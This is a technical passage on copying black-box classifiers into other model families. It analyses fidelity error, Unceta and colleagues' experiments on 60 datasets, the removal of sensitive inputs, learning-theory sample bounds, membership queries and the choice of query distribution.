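Unceta and colleagues split the fidelity error using an *optimal copy*, written f_C^∞, which is the member of H_C closest to the original. They treat it as the copy that infinitely many queries would produce. The *capacity error* is the disagreement between the original and the optimal copy. The *coverage error* is the disagreement between the optimal copy and the actual one, and they attribute it to the finite number of queries. Adding the two can count too much, so they include an *interaction error*:

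fidelity error = capacity error + coverage error + interaction error

For two classes, the interaction error equals −2 times the probability that the original and the copy agree with each other but not with the optimal copy. In the second row of the table, the optimal copy is "at most 0.6" and the capacity error is 0.15. Suppose the copier obtains "always negative" instead. This copy disagrees with the optimal copy everywhere up to 0.6, so the coverage error is 0.45. On the left region, which has probability 0.15, the copy agrees with the original and the optimal copy does not, so the interaction error is −0.30. The three errors sum to 0.30, the probability that the copy disagrees with the original. The formula fails with three or more classes, because the three models can return three different classes for one input.

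The coverage error is hard to interpret when the projection is not unique. Suppose queries are uniform, we take "always negative" as the optimal copy, and the copier obtains "at most 0.6". The coverage error is then 0.60, even though no member of H_C has a lower fidelity error than "at most 0.6". Unceta and colleagues write that the copy approaches the optimal one as the number of queries grows, but when two copies tie for the lowest fidelity error, it may approach the one we did not take as optimal.

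It is safer to compare errors than to compare models. Let R(f) be the fidelity error of f, let R* be the lowest value, or the limit of the lowest values, that R takes in H_C, and let f_N be a member with the lowest empirical error on the N queries. Then

R(f_C) = R* + [ R(f_N) − R* ] + [ R(f_C) − R(f_N) ]

The choice of H_C determines the floor R*. The difference R(f_N) − R* is the extra error from having only N queries. The difference R(f_C) − R(f_N) is the change in error when training doesn't find f_N, and it can be negative if training finds a better copy instead. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call R* the approximation error and R(f_N) − R* the estimation error. Several members of H_C may tie for closest, but this doesn't affect R*, because they all have the same error.

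Training can add a large error even with unlimited queries. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, each region's probability is spread evenly within it. The copier codes the labels as −1 and +1, fits a straight-line score by least squares, and labels an input positive when its score is above zero. Such copies are all one-sided rules, and H_C contains one with an error of 0.15. But the fitted line is positive only below about 0.28, so the copy misses the whole positive region and returns "positive" on most of the left region. Its error is 0.44, worse than "always negative". The floor accounts for 0.15 of this error and training for the other 0.29, while the sample adds nothing. In the decomposition by Unceta and colleagues, the training failure would appear as coverage error, which would normally be a reason to send more queries. More queries wouldn't help here, and the copier should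 change the training loss instead.

### Copies of sixty classifiers

Unceta and colleagues tested how much the choice of family matters by copying classifiers for 60 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning benchmarks. They started with 122 data sets and removed those that were very small, had a rare class or had too few examples for their number of attributes. Of those left, 42 had two classes and 18 had more.

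The originals were neural networks, random forests, two kinds of boosted classifier and two kinds of support vector machine. A random forest is a collection of decision trees whose votes are combined. A linear support vector machine separates the classes with a flat boundary, while the other kind can have a curved one. For each original, Unceta and colleagues drew a million synthetic inputs uniformly, adjusted the set so that every class was equally common, and trained three copies on it: a decision tree, a random forest and a logistic regression, which can produce only flat boundaries. They repeated every experiment 100 times and did not tune the copies.

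Balancing the classes is a choice of query distribution. In the toy example, it would give the positive region a probability of 0.5, the negative region to its left about 0.21, and the negative region to its right about 0.29. The closest one-sided copy would then be "at most 0.6", with no tie.

Tree and forest copies were usually about as accurate as their originals on real test data, while the results for logistic regression varied much more. Two data sets show opposite patterns:

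| Data set | Original | Accuracy of original | Tree copy | Forest copy | Logistic copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| energy-y1 | neural network | 0.96 | 0.96 | – | 0.78 |
| musk-1 | linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

On energy-y1, the logistic copy disagreed with the original on 23% of the real cases. A shortage of queries can't explain this, because a million labels are plenty to fit a logistic regression on eight attributes, and the tree copy succeeded with the same number. Unceta and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the logistic copy's limited capacity, since the original's boundary is not flat. Capacity probably explains most of it, but the straight-line example shows that the training loss can add to the floor. The floor also depends on the query distribution. The copier sought agreement across the whole input range, and a flat boundary fitted only where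 real cases lie might have agreed with the original on more of them.

On musk-1, the logistic copy matched the original's accuracy, as expected, since both models draw flat boundaries. The tree copy did little better than chance. Unceta and colleagues say the hypothesis space is well chosen here and attribute the poor result to coverage error, arguing that a million queries are too few for such a complex problem. They are right in the sense that, by the staircase argument, a large enough tree can approximate a flat boundary arbitrarily closely, but the same number of queries was enough for logistic regression.

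The difference arises because some families need more queries than others. The musk data have 166 attributes, and a linear classifier can weigh all of them at once. A tree trained on a million queries has at most a million leaves. If it is evenly balanced, it applies about 20 tests to each input, so most of the attributes play no part in any one decision. A forest combines trees that use different attributes, which may be why it did better than the single tree. The error on musk-1 came from sampling, but the choice of H_C determined how many queries would have been enough.

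A copy can disagree with the original even when both belong to the same model family. On a data set of Indian liver patients, the original and one of its copies were both random forests, yet they disagreed on 37% of the real cases. Unceta and colleagues list this data set among those where at least one class fills only a small part of the input space, so random queries rarely land in that part.

A copy also does not have to be as complex as the original. On the wine data and on one of the breast cancer data sets, logistic copies were about as accurate as their more complex originals. Mozilla, which has built copying into its open-source tool PRESC, advises in *Machine Learning Classifier Copies* that the copy's family should be at least as complex as the original. This rule of thumb is cautious, because H_C only has to contain the function that the original learned, and a complex model may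 have learned a simple function.

In two cases the original classifier returned the same class for every input. Logistic regression can represent a constant rule like this. The only reason Unceta and colleagues report no logistic copies of these two originals is that the training procedure needs examples of at least two classes.

A weakness in the study's design limits comparisons between families of originals. Unceta and colleagues sorted the data sets alphabetically, divided them into groups of ten and assigned one type of original to each group. This kept them from choosing favourable pairings, but it also made the type of original vary with the data. Both musk data sets, for example, have a linear original and many attributes, so we can't tell from their results how much of the trees' difficulty comes from the type of original and how much from the number of attributes.

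Comparing copies of a single original avoids this problem. Mozilla suggests copying a model into several very different hypothesis spaces and using the fidelity of the copies to learn about the original. Someone who had never seen inside the musk-1 classifier could infer from the table that its boundary is probably close to flat. Mozilla also advises that if a copy stops improving as the number of queries grows, its family may be too simple. The copier can check this by comparing the copy's error on its training queries with its error on fresh ones. If the copy disagrees with the original on the training queries, the cause is either H_C or the training procedure. If it fits those queries but does badly on fresh ones, the sample was too small for the family.

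### Choosing a family for what the original lacks

So far the best hypothesis space has been the one with the lowest fidelity error. The original model's own family would be hard to beat by that standard, but an owner who wants to replace a model often can't use that family. In their paper on environmental adaptation, Unceta and colleagues describe the requirements on a model as a set of constraints. When the constraints change, the owner can look for another model in the old hypothesis space if some of its members still meet them, but otherwise needs a new space. For example, a regulator might require a model to be fully interpretable, which would rule out every support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel.

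Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2021), in *Differential Replication for Credit Scoring in Regulated Environments*, use the term *differential replication* for finding a model that satisfies the new constraints and keeps the old model's behaviour. Copying is one way to do it. The idea depends on the difference between a model and the function it computes, since two models from different families can classify every point in the same way. They borrow terms from biology, calling a model's internals its genotype and its decision boundary its phenotype.

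The toy classifier could be a decision tree with two questions or a neural network with thousands of weights. Both would return the same labels, but a person could understand only the tree. The copier therefore has to check constraints such as interpretability, speed and compatibility with a software system on the model itself, while fidelity is measured by the error of the function the model computes.

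Two model families often have few functions in common. Unceta and colleagues give a logistic regression and a decision tree as an example of two models that could behave identically. With a single input this happens often, since both can represent any rule that splits the input at one threshold. With two or more inputs, a finite tree can match a logistic regression exactly only if the regression's boundary depends on a single input or the regression always predicts the same class. Otherwise the tree has to approximate the boundary with a staircase.

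Adding a constraint to H_C removes members, so it can raise the floor but never lower it. Requiring a readable tree, for example, limits the tree's size. Unceta and colleagues chose trees partly because they are usually easy to interpret, but their 60-data-set study doesn't measure how much fidelity a readable tree would lose. They let each tree grow until every leaf held a single query, and a tree with hundreds of thousands of leaves is too large to read. The good results for trees therefore come from a much larger hypothesis space than a regulator would accept.

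A model that learns online, updating as each new case arrives, needs a training procedure that accepts data in small pieces. Mozilla's tool can build copies from a continuous stream of queries, but only in model families that have such a procedure. In the Lending Club example, Unceta and colleagues copied a network into one that could keep learning. After training on a few hundred real loans, the copy detected good and bad loans at about the same rate. Once a copy learns from new correct labels, it is meant to diverge from the original, so its fidelity error no longer measures how well it performs.

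Differential replication can continue over several generations, with each new model inheriting its behaviour from the last. This is risky if an intermediate family was too small. Suppose an owner first copies the toy classifier into the one-sided rule "at most 0.6", and years later copies that rule into the family of intervals. The interval from 0 to 0.6 can match the first copy perfectly, but it still disagrees with the original on 30% of inputs. Copying the original directly into intervals could have given zero error. An owner who expects to copy again should keep the original available for queries.

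### Removing inputs from the copy

An owner may also want the copy to ignore some of the original's inputs, because they are no longer available or because using them would be unfair. This restricts H_C to functions whose output doesn't depend on those inputs. If the original gives different labels to two cases that are identical in all the remaining inputs, the copy must disagree with the original on at least one of them.

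Let the toy classifier have a second input g, which is 0 for 70% of queries and 1 for the other 30%, regardless of x. When g is 0, the classifier is positive from 0.3 to 0.6 as before. When g is 1, it is positive from 0.3 to 0.8. If the copy sees only x, then for any x above 0.6 and up to 0.8 the correct answer is "negative" 70% of the time and "positive" 30% of the time. The best copy returns "negative" there and is wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of all inputs. In general, if u stands for the inputs that remain, the lowest possible error is

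E[ 1 − max_y P( f_O = y | u ) ]

For each u, the best copy returns the most common of the original's labels, and the expression averages how often that label is wrong.

In this example, the copy applies the larger group's rule to everyone, so all of the error falls on the smaller group. The copy gives a different label from the original classifier to one in five inputs with g equal to 1, and to no input with g equal to 0. Which group is larger depends on the query distribution, so a copier who drew mostly inputs with g equal to 1 would get a copy that applies the other rule. If the two groups were equally common, both rules would have an error of 10%, and the projection would again not be unique.

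Removing inputs also undermines two general claims about copying. Unceta and colleagues write that the synthetic set is always separable, meaning that some classifier can fit all its labels, and Mozilla writes that overfitting is not an issue. Both claims require the labels to be a fixed function of the inputs the copy receives. Without g, the labels between 0.6 and 0.8 look random. A copy that memorised many queries and gave each new input the label of its nearest neighbour would be wrong on 42% of inputs in that range, because two independent draws of g differ that often. Its total error would be about 8.4%, compared with 6% for the best copy.

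Unceta and colleagues tried removing inputs on a data set of 660 superheroes with 177 attributes. These included superpowers, hair colour, height, weight, gender and race, according to BBVA's *Superheroes fight AI algorithms' gender bias*. The original, a neural network with two hidden layers, predicted whether a character was good, with neutral and unknown characters counted as bad. Unceta and colleagues generated synthetic superheroes with all the attributes, recorded the original's labels, deleted gender and race, and trained a copy with the same architecture on the remaining attributes. The copy classified 68% of the real characters correctly and disagreed with the original on 18%.

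They attribute the 18% to the information lost with the two attributes. That loss surely explains some of it, but sampling and training errors also contribute, and a million queries cover a space of 177 attributes very thinly. A second copy with the same architecture that kept gender and race would help separate these causes. Its hypothesis space would contain the original, so all of its error would come from sampling and training.

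Before removing gender and race, Unceta and colleagues checked whether a model could predict them from the other attributes. The average accuracy across classes was 0.42 for gender and 0.28 for race, so they concluded that the other attributes were independent of both. Low accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a better model might have found a connection. The figures are also hard to judge without knowing the number of classes. Guessing would score 0.50 with two gender categories and 0.33 with three, so 0.42 could be worse or better than chance.

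The check also misses a way for bias to survive. The original classifier learned from real characters, and may have used another attribute, such as hair colour, as a substitute for gender. A faithful copy would reproduce this, because hair colour is still among its inputs. The copy has little opportunity to learn a new substitute if the copier draws each attribute independently, because gender is then unrelated to the other attributes in the synthetic inputs, apart from any link that balancing the classes introduces.

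BBVA calls the copy "race- and gender-blind", which is true of its inputs but may not be true of its decisions. *Using Copies to Remove Sensitive Data* (Unceta Mendieta, Nin and Pujol, 2019) itself describes the approach as naïve, and the paper on environmental adaptation limits it to cases where the remaining attributes don't reveal the sensitive ones. To remove a bias that the original carries in other attributes, an owner has to deliberately give up some fidelity, for instance by adding a fairness measure to the training loss.

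## Is copying easier than learning from data?

Copying has two advantages over ordinary learning: the labels contain no errors, and the copier can get an unlimited number of them. Unceta and colleagues conclude that copying is not learning in the usual sense. Learning theory supports part of their case, but it also shows that the number of queries needed depends heavily on whether H_C contains the original, and that finding a good copy can require an infeasible amount of computation even with unlimited labels.

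### The argument that copying is not learning

In ordinary learning, labels come from the world, and the inputs rarely determine them completely. Two loan applicants with identical attributes may have different outcomes, and no classifier can be right about both. A model that fits every training label has therefore usually overfitted. Practitioners prevent this by limiting the model's capacity, and they choose the limit by testing several on a validation set of labelled data kept out of training.

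An original classifier with hard labels always gives the same input the same label. Unceta and colleagues infer that some copy with enough capacity fits the whole synthetic set, so the empirical fidelity error can always reach zero. Any remaining error is then the gap between performance on the queries and performance on fresh inputs, which shrinks with more queries. They write that copying can, in theory, be done without loss.

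A real copier has to stop somewhere, so they add a preference for simple copies. Let Ω(θ) measure the capacity of a copy, and let θ† be the parameters with the lowest empirical error when capacity is ignored. The copier then solves

minimise Ω(θ) subject to | R_emp(θ) − R_emp(θ†) | < τ

where τ is a small tolerance. The solution is the simplest copy that fits the queries about as well as any copy can. Someone learning from noisy data doesn't know how low the training error ought to be, and has to look for a compromise between error and capacity. The copier knows that the right value is zero.

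Their illustration copies a small neural network into a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

The machine labels an input by a vote of the training inputs, giving more weight to similar ones. When γ is large, similarity falls quickly with distance, so each query affects only the area close to it and the boundary can be very intricate. Unceta and colleagues started with a γ large enough to give zero empirical error and lowered it until that error had changed by more than 0.0001. The boundary became smoother and the error on new inputs fell. They conclude that a copier can set capacity during training, without the usual validation step.

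### Consistent labels are not enough

Whether a copy can fit all the labels depends on the copy's model family as well as on the labels. The labels from the ten queries to the toy classifier are consistent, but every one-sided rule gets at least three of them wrong. Statuto and colleagues state that zero empirical error is guaranteed if the original belongs to the copy's hypothesis space. Jiménez and Pujol claim zero error only for "expressive" copy families.

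An expressive family can fit the queries without containing the original. For example, a decision tree with no limit on its size can fit any labels on a finite set of distinct inputs, even when the labels come from an original with a diagonal boundary, which no finite tree can match exactly. The tree could fit random labels just as well, so zero empirical error is weak evidence that it is a good copy.

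In the toy example, a tree that splits halfway between neighbouring queries with different labels is still a good copy, with an average fidelity error of about 1/N after N uniform queries, or 1% after a hundred. The example has only one input, so the queries soon lie close together everywhere, but they never do with the 166 attributes of musk-1, where the tree copy failed.

### How many queries are enough?

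Suppose H_C is finite and contains the original, and the copier picks any member that agrees with all the queries. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's fidelity error is at most ε after

N = (1/ε) ( ln|H_C| + ln(1/δ) )

random queries, where |H_C| is the number of copies in the family. The proof is short. A copy with an error above ε agrees with one random query with probability below 1 − ε, and with all N of them with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). The chance that any bad copy survives is at most |H_C| times that. Setting the product equal to δ gives the formula.

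If H_C may lack the original, the copier can't simply discard every copy that makes a mistake, and has to estimate error rates instead. Hoeffding's inequality, which Krishnamurthy (2017) uses for this purpose in lecture notes, limits the chance that one copy's empirical error is off by more than t to 2e^(−2Nt²). If every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the copy with the lowest empirical error is within ε of the best in the family. Adding up the chances of failure over the family gives

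N = (2/ε²) ln( 2|H_C|/δ )

Here are both bounds for an ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence:

| | H_C contains the original | H_C may lack the original |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed fidelity error | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 above the lowest in H_C |
| Queries for a family of 2^20 copies | 1,686 | 351,037 |
| Largest family that a million queries cover | 2^14,422 copies | 2^66 copies |

A million queries are enough for either case in the middle row. The bottom row shows how long a copy's description can be for the guarantee to hold with that many queries. The limit is 14,422 bits if the original is in H_C, but only 66 bits if it isn't, which is roughly the size of one 64-bit number.

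The gap arises because a single disagreement is enough to rule out a copy when a perfect one exists. If a copy has a 1% error, about 300 random queries will find a disagreement 95% of the time. When no copy is perfect, the copier has to compare error rates instead, which can take far more queries. For example, no one-sided copy can perfectly match a toy classifier whose positive region ends at 0.59. "Always negative" has an error of 0.29 and "at most 0.59" has an error of 0.30, and the copier needs about 16,000 queries to pick the better one 95% of the time.

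### Infinite families

Most families of models have continuous parameters and so contain infinitely many copies, which makes the formulas above useless as they stand. The usual replacement for ln|H_C| is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension. A family *shatters* a set of inputs if its members can produce every possible labelling of that set, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Intervals, for example, have VC dimension 2. They shatter any two points, since an interval can contain both, either or neither, but they can't shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.

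*Comparative Learning* (2022) recounts that the VC dimension, d, determines the necessary sample size whether or not the family contains the function being learned. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of queries grows as d/ε if the family is guaranteed to contain the function and as d/ε² if it may not. In the toy example, one-sided rules and intervals both have a VC dimension of 2, but only intervals get the faster d/ε rate, because only they include the original classifier.

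Servedio gives the VC dimension, d, of flat boundaries as one more than the number of inputs. For musk-1, d is 167, so d/ε is 16,700 for an error ε of 0.01. The original classifier had a flat boundary, so the logistic copy was a case of realisable learning, and a million queries was comfortably enough. Decision trees of unlimited size have an infinite VC dimension, so no number of random queries guarantees a good copy of every possible original.

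The slower rate for the agnostic case allows for partly random labels, but a copier's labels are never random. Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*, studied the copier's situation, in which a fixed function supplies the labels but may lie outside the family. They found that, for every d, noise-free labels reduce the number of samples needed to about d/ε for some families of VC dimension d, while other such families still need on the order of d/ε².

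They also found families for which a learner can achieve the faster rate only if it may return a model from outside the family. Any method that stays inside the family, including empirical risk minimisation, has the slower rate. This matters for copying because an owner who chose H_C to satisfy a regulator or a software system can't accept a copy from outside it.

A copier also knows the query distribution exactly, whereas an ordinary learner sees only a sample from an unknown one. This knowledge helps little by itself. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, by Ben-David, Lu and Pál, compares learners with and without access to unlabelled data, and concludes that access doesn't improve the guaranteed sample sizes without strong further assumptions.

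### Setting capacity without a validation set

Unceta and colleagues are right that training error is a better guide in copying than in ordinary learning. When labels are noisy, reducing the training error eventually means fitting the noise. In copying, the labels are the classifier's own outputs, so a copy that disagrees with one is wrong at that point.

A copier has little reason to avoid validation, because fresh labelled inputs are easy to get. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 33,400 extra queries, or 3% of the million used in the main experiments, are enough to measure the error of twenty copies with different values of γ, each to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. Unceta and colleagues used error on fresh inputs to show that lowering γ had helped.

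The tolerance can also remove real behaviour from the copy. With a million queries and τ at 0.0001, the copy may disagree with almost a hundred of them. If the toy classifier also returned "positive" between 0.9 and 0.90005, about fifty queries would land there, and the least-capacity copy could ignore them all to use two fewer boundary points. Such a small positive region is always part of what the original does, whereas in noisy data it would often be a mistake that a good model should smooth over. Preferring the simpler copy means assuming that the original is simple between the queries, which is often reasonable but doesn't follow from the labels being clean.

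The width parameter γ is also an imperfect measure of capacity. For every positive γ, a Gaussian-kernel machine with suitable weights can fit any labels on distinct inputs, so the VC dimension is infinite throughout the experiment. The empirical error rises as γ falls only because training limits the size of the weights, or because the computer's arithmetic is inexact. The smallest acceptable γ therefore depends on the limit on the weights, which the copier has to set separately.

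### Is the least-capacity copy unique?

The earlier example of swapped hidden units shows that a convex Ω does not guarantee a unique solution, although the two solutions in that example label every input the same way. In worse cases, the solutions label some inputs differently, or no solution exists.

A convex penalty may be the same for different copies. If capacity means the number of boundary points, every interval that fits the ten toy queries has a capacity of two. A constant penalty is convex, but it doesn't favour [0.3, 0.6], which is a perfect copy, over [0.21, 0.69], which is wrong on 18% of inputs.

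A *strictly* convex penalty, one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, removes such ties only if the set of allowed parameters is also convex. Suppose H_C contains the rules "positive when x is at most t", with t from 0 to 1, and the copier has so many uniform queries that the empirical error equals the true error. The error is lowest, at 0.30, when t = 0 and when t = 0.6, and it rises to 0.60 in between. If the copier allows any error up to and including 0.02 above the minimum, t may lie between 0 and 0.02 or between 0.58 and 0.62, but not in between. The penalty (t − 0.3)² is strictly convex, yet t = 0.02 and t = 0.58 both give its lowest value on the allowed set. The two copies disagree on 56% of inputs.

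Sometimes no copy minimises the penalty while fitting all the labels. Suppose a copy returns "positive" when wx + c is above zero, has penalty w² + c², and fits all the labels. Halving both w and c changes no label and cuts the penalty to a quarter. The copier can repeat this forever, but the penalty reaches zero only at w = c = 0, where the copy gives every input the same label and no longer fits.

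The claim does hold for support vector machines, the case that Unceta and colleagues probably had in mind. These usually minimise the *hinge loss*, which penalises a query unless its score is on the correct side of zero by a fixed margin. The margin prevents the weights from shrinking indefinitely. Because the hinge loss is convex in the weights, the allowed weights form a convex set. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, exactly one solution exists, again provided that the constraint allows equality. There is no such guarantee for neural networks and decision trees.

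### Learning with membership queries

Computational learning theory has considered learners with clean labels and free choice of inputs since it began. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable", usually credited with founding the field, already included membership queries. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that Valiant's original model differs from the one now taught under his name. In the original, the learner receives only random positive examples, may query any input, and must return a classifier with no false positives. Given the four positive inputs from the toy example and no further queries, it would have to return [0.34, 0.56], because any wider interval might include a negative input.

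Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in that model, flat boundaries in two or more dimensions can be learned only with queries.

In 1988 Dana Angluin studied learners that combine membership queries with *equivalence queries*. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model and receives either confirmation that it is exactly right or an input on which it is wrong. The original classifier can't answer equivalence queries, but Servedio describes an easy substitute, in which the learner draws about ln(1/δ)/ε random inputs and compares its model's labels with the original's. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that the error is below 1% (ε = 0.01), this again takes about 300 queries. Any efficient method for Angluin's setting can therefore copy the original efficiently, provided the original belongs to the class of functions the method can learn.

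Servedio illustrates what queries add with a function of many yes/no inputs that depends on only a few of them. Suppose an original has 1,000 inputs and only three matter. By the realisable bound, about 2,750 random examples are enough to identify a good copy. But finding that copy is slow, because there are 166 million ways to choose three inputs, and for arbitrary distributions nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. Membership queries make the search easy. The copier takes two cases with different labels and, in one of them, changes half of the inputs on which they differ to match the other. The label must switch either with that half or with the rest, so the copier keeps the half that switches it and repeats. About ten queries isolate one input that matters.

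Queries help more with some families than others. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares how the number of labels grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. For a single threshold, choosing the queries reduces the number of labels from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), because the learner can halve the range each time. The same holds for flat boundaries in two dimensions. For intervals, the worst case stays at about 1/ε, because the positive region may be tiny and every query outside it returns the same answer. The toy classifier is not a worst case, because its positive region covers 30% of the range and a few random queries will find it.

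When the copy hypothesis space does not contain the original classifier, the benefit of querying depends on whether the distribution is fixed and known. According to *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), membership queries do not help an agnostic learner that must succeed under every distribution, but they do help one that faces a fixed, known distribution. A copier who chooses P_Z is in the second situation, so queries can help.

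The claim that copying is not learning is therefore fair if "learning" means learning from a fixed, noisy data set, but not if it means everything learning theory covers. Single-pass copying is closer to ordinary learning than Angluin's setting is, because it gives up the advantage of using earlier answers to choose later queries.

### What remains hard when labels are free

The bounds on queries assume that the copier can find the copy with the lowest empirical error. They don't limit how long the search takes, and for some originals it takes too long to be practical.

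The clearest examples come from cryptography. A *pseudorandom function* is a quick rule controlled by a secret key, and without the key no efficient procedure can tell its answers from coin tosses. A 128-bit key gives 2^128 possible functions, so by the realisable bound only about 9,200 queries are enough. Searching through 2^128 keys is infeasible, however, and Servedio explains why no efficient copying method can exist. Such a method would predict fresh labels well for the pseudorandom function but not for true coin tosses, and so would tell the two apart. This holds for uniform inputs, for freely chosen queries and for any type of copy that is quick to evaluate.

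Servedio reports that even fairly simple circuits, with five layers of majority votes, can compute such functions if certain large numbers are hard to factor. A majority vote is a simple kind of artificial neuron, so some modest neural networks would then be impossible to copy in practice. A credit model is unlikely to behave like a cipher, but the result rules out a general guarantee that enough queries and an expressive model family will produce a faithful copy in reasonable time.

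Copying can also be hard when the copy must take a particular form. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) consider an original that some decision tree of a given size matches exactly. The task is to find a tree of the same size that is nearly as good. They mention translating an opaque model into a readable one as a use for it. They prove that the task is NP-hard, even when the copier may tolerate a small constant error, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge range of problems for which decades of research have found none.

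The task is also just as hard if the copier receives a full description of the original and of the distribution, even when that description is itself a decision tree. So even a copier with more than black-box access could be unable to find the small tree quickly.

The proof relies on specially constructed distributions, and a copier can choose an easier one. Koch and colleagues cite a 2022 algorithm that solves the problem for yes/no inputs drawn uniformly, in time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in the size of the tree. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a similar running time for the agnostic version, where there may be no small tree that matches the original and the copier wants one close to the best small tree, although the time grows faster as the permitted error shrinks. Both results guarantee fidelity only on uniform inputs, so an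 owner who needs a small tree that agrees with the original on real loan applicants, whose attributes are far from uniform, can't rely on either.

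## Which inputs should be sent to the original classifier?

The query distribution P_Z determines where the copy has to match the original, so a low fidelity error on the queries doesn't guarantee a low fidelity error on the inputs the copy receives in use.

A simple bound limits the damage. Let Q be the distribution of those inputs, and suppose Q never makes an input more than c times as likely as P_Z does. Then

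fidelity error under Q ≤ c × fidelity error under P_Z

because each disagreement weighs at most c times as much under Q. In the toy example, suppose the queries are uniform on [0, 1] but real inputs all fall evenly between 0.25 and 0.35, so that c is 10. The copy that is positive on [0.27, 0.63] has an error of 6% on uniform inputs and 30% on the real ones. The Lending Club copy disagreed with its original on 4% of synthetic inputs and 45% of real loans, so c must have been above 10 there.

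### Uniform, normal and data-like queries

The copier needs only a lower and an upper limit for each attribute to draw uniform queries. The queries are spread evenly over every combination of values within those limits, including combinations that no real case will ever have. One bad limit can therefore waste most of the queries. Suppose nearly everyone in a sample earns less than 100,000 euros but one person earns 10 million. If the copier takes the income range from that sample, 99% of uniform queries will have an income above 100,000 euros. Mozilla advises checking for such outliers by hand when software has read the ranges from data.

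With many attributes, uniform queries miss the real cases even when the limits are sensible. Suppose the original classifier takes 100 unrelated attributes, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the copier draws each attribute uniformly between −3 and 3. Fewer than one query in ten billion lands in the ball around the mean that contains 99% of real cases, because a uniform query has too many attributes with large values.

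For data with many attributes, Unceta and colleagues therefore recommend normal queries, although they base this on experience and report no experiment. Normal queries require a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, and few of them fall near the edges of the range. In the toy example, about 1.5% of queries drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.194 fall between 0.9 and 1, compared with 10% of uniform queries. Drawing each attribute separately also ignores correlations between attributes. If income and tax paid rise together, many of the queries will describe people with high incomes who pay almost no tax.

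An owner who still has the data, or similar data, can draw queries that resemble real cases, but these queries will miss any regions the data don't cover. Suppose real inputs to the toy classifier fall only between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.4 and 0.5. The rule "positive when x is at least 0.3" then has a fidelity error of zero, although it disagrees with the original everywhere above 0.6, which is 40% of the range. This disagreement matters only if an input such as 0.8 later arrives, or if someone uses the copy to ask what would happen to an unusual case, which Unceta and colleagues mention as an extreme use.

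A copier who can't decide between two distributions can draw half the queries from each. The copy's error on the mixture is the average of its errors on the two distributions, so neither error can be more than twice the error on the mixture.

Attributes such as marital status have no range to draw from, so Mozilla's software needs a list of categories and how often each should occur. If there are no data, the copier has to guess these frequencies.

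### When a class fills almost none of the space

Under uniform queries, each class appears in proportion to the volume it occupies, and that volume can be tiny even when the class looks large. Suppose an original takes d attributes between 0 and 1 and returns "positive" inside the largest ball that fits in this cube. The ball touches every face of the cube. For even d, it fills a share of

(π/4)^(d/2) / (d/2)!

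of the volume, where the exclamation mark means multiplying all whole numbers up to d/2. The share falls quickly as d grows, because more and more of the cube's volume lies in its corners:

| Number of attributes | Share of the cube inside the ball | Expected positives in a million uniform queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 785,000 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 2,490 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 0.025 |

With 20 attributes, there is a 97.5% chance that a million queries all come back negative. The copy would then always predict negative, and its fidelity error under uniform queries would be about 2.5 in 100 million, which is excellent by that measure. More queries would eventually land in the ball, but an owner who cares about the positive class has chosen the wrong distribution.

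Normal queries do better here because the ball is at the centre of the cube. If the copier centres the queries there too and sets the spread so that 99% of each attribute's values fall between 0 and 1, about 2,300 in a million land in the 20-dimensional ball. Almost none would land in a positive region of the same size in a corner of the cube, and Mozilla warns that samplers of this kind favour classes near the centre over equally large ones further out.

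Unceta and colleagues found volume imbalance in three of their 60 data sets, those on US Congress votes, Indian liver patients and image segments. The classes were reasonably balanced in the training data, but uniform queries produced very few examples of at least one class. A copy trained on such queries tends to get the rare class wrong, because those mistakes add little to the empirical risk.

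### What balancing the classes changes

The usual remedy is to include the same number of queries from each class in the synthetic set. Unceta and colleagues did this in their main experiments, and Mozilla's software offers it as an option. Balancing the classes changes the quantity that training minimises.

To see how, let m be the share of positive queries that the copy misses, a the share of negative queries that it wrongly calls positive, and p₊ and p₋ the shares of the two classes among the queries. The empirical fidelity error is then

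R_emp = p₊ m + p₋ a

Balancing replaces both p₊ and p₋ with ½, so it minimises the *balanced error*, ½m + ½a. The faulty class-split formula in the preprint by Unceta and colleagues equals m + a − ½, which is twice the balanced error minus one half, so minimising that formula also minimises the balanced error.

The ten-dimensional ball shows how far apart the two errors can be. Here are three imperfect copies, two of which have the right shape but the wrong size:

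| Copy | Error under uniform queries | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|
| Ball with a radius 10% too small | 0.16% | 33% |
| Always negative | 0.25% | 50% |
| Ball with a radius 10% too large | 0.40% | 0.2% |

With uniform queries, the ball that is too large ranks last, below even a copy that never returns "positive". With balanced queries, it ranks first by a wide margin, because a missed positive now counts about 400 times as much as a false alarm. Balancing does no harm if H_C contains the original, since the exact match has zero error either way, but in the agnostic case it favours copies that return the rare class too often.

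Balancing makes sense if the owner's real cases split evenly between the classes. But it corrects only the proportions, so the negative queries are still spread over the whole cube, regardless of where the real negative cases are.

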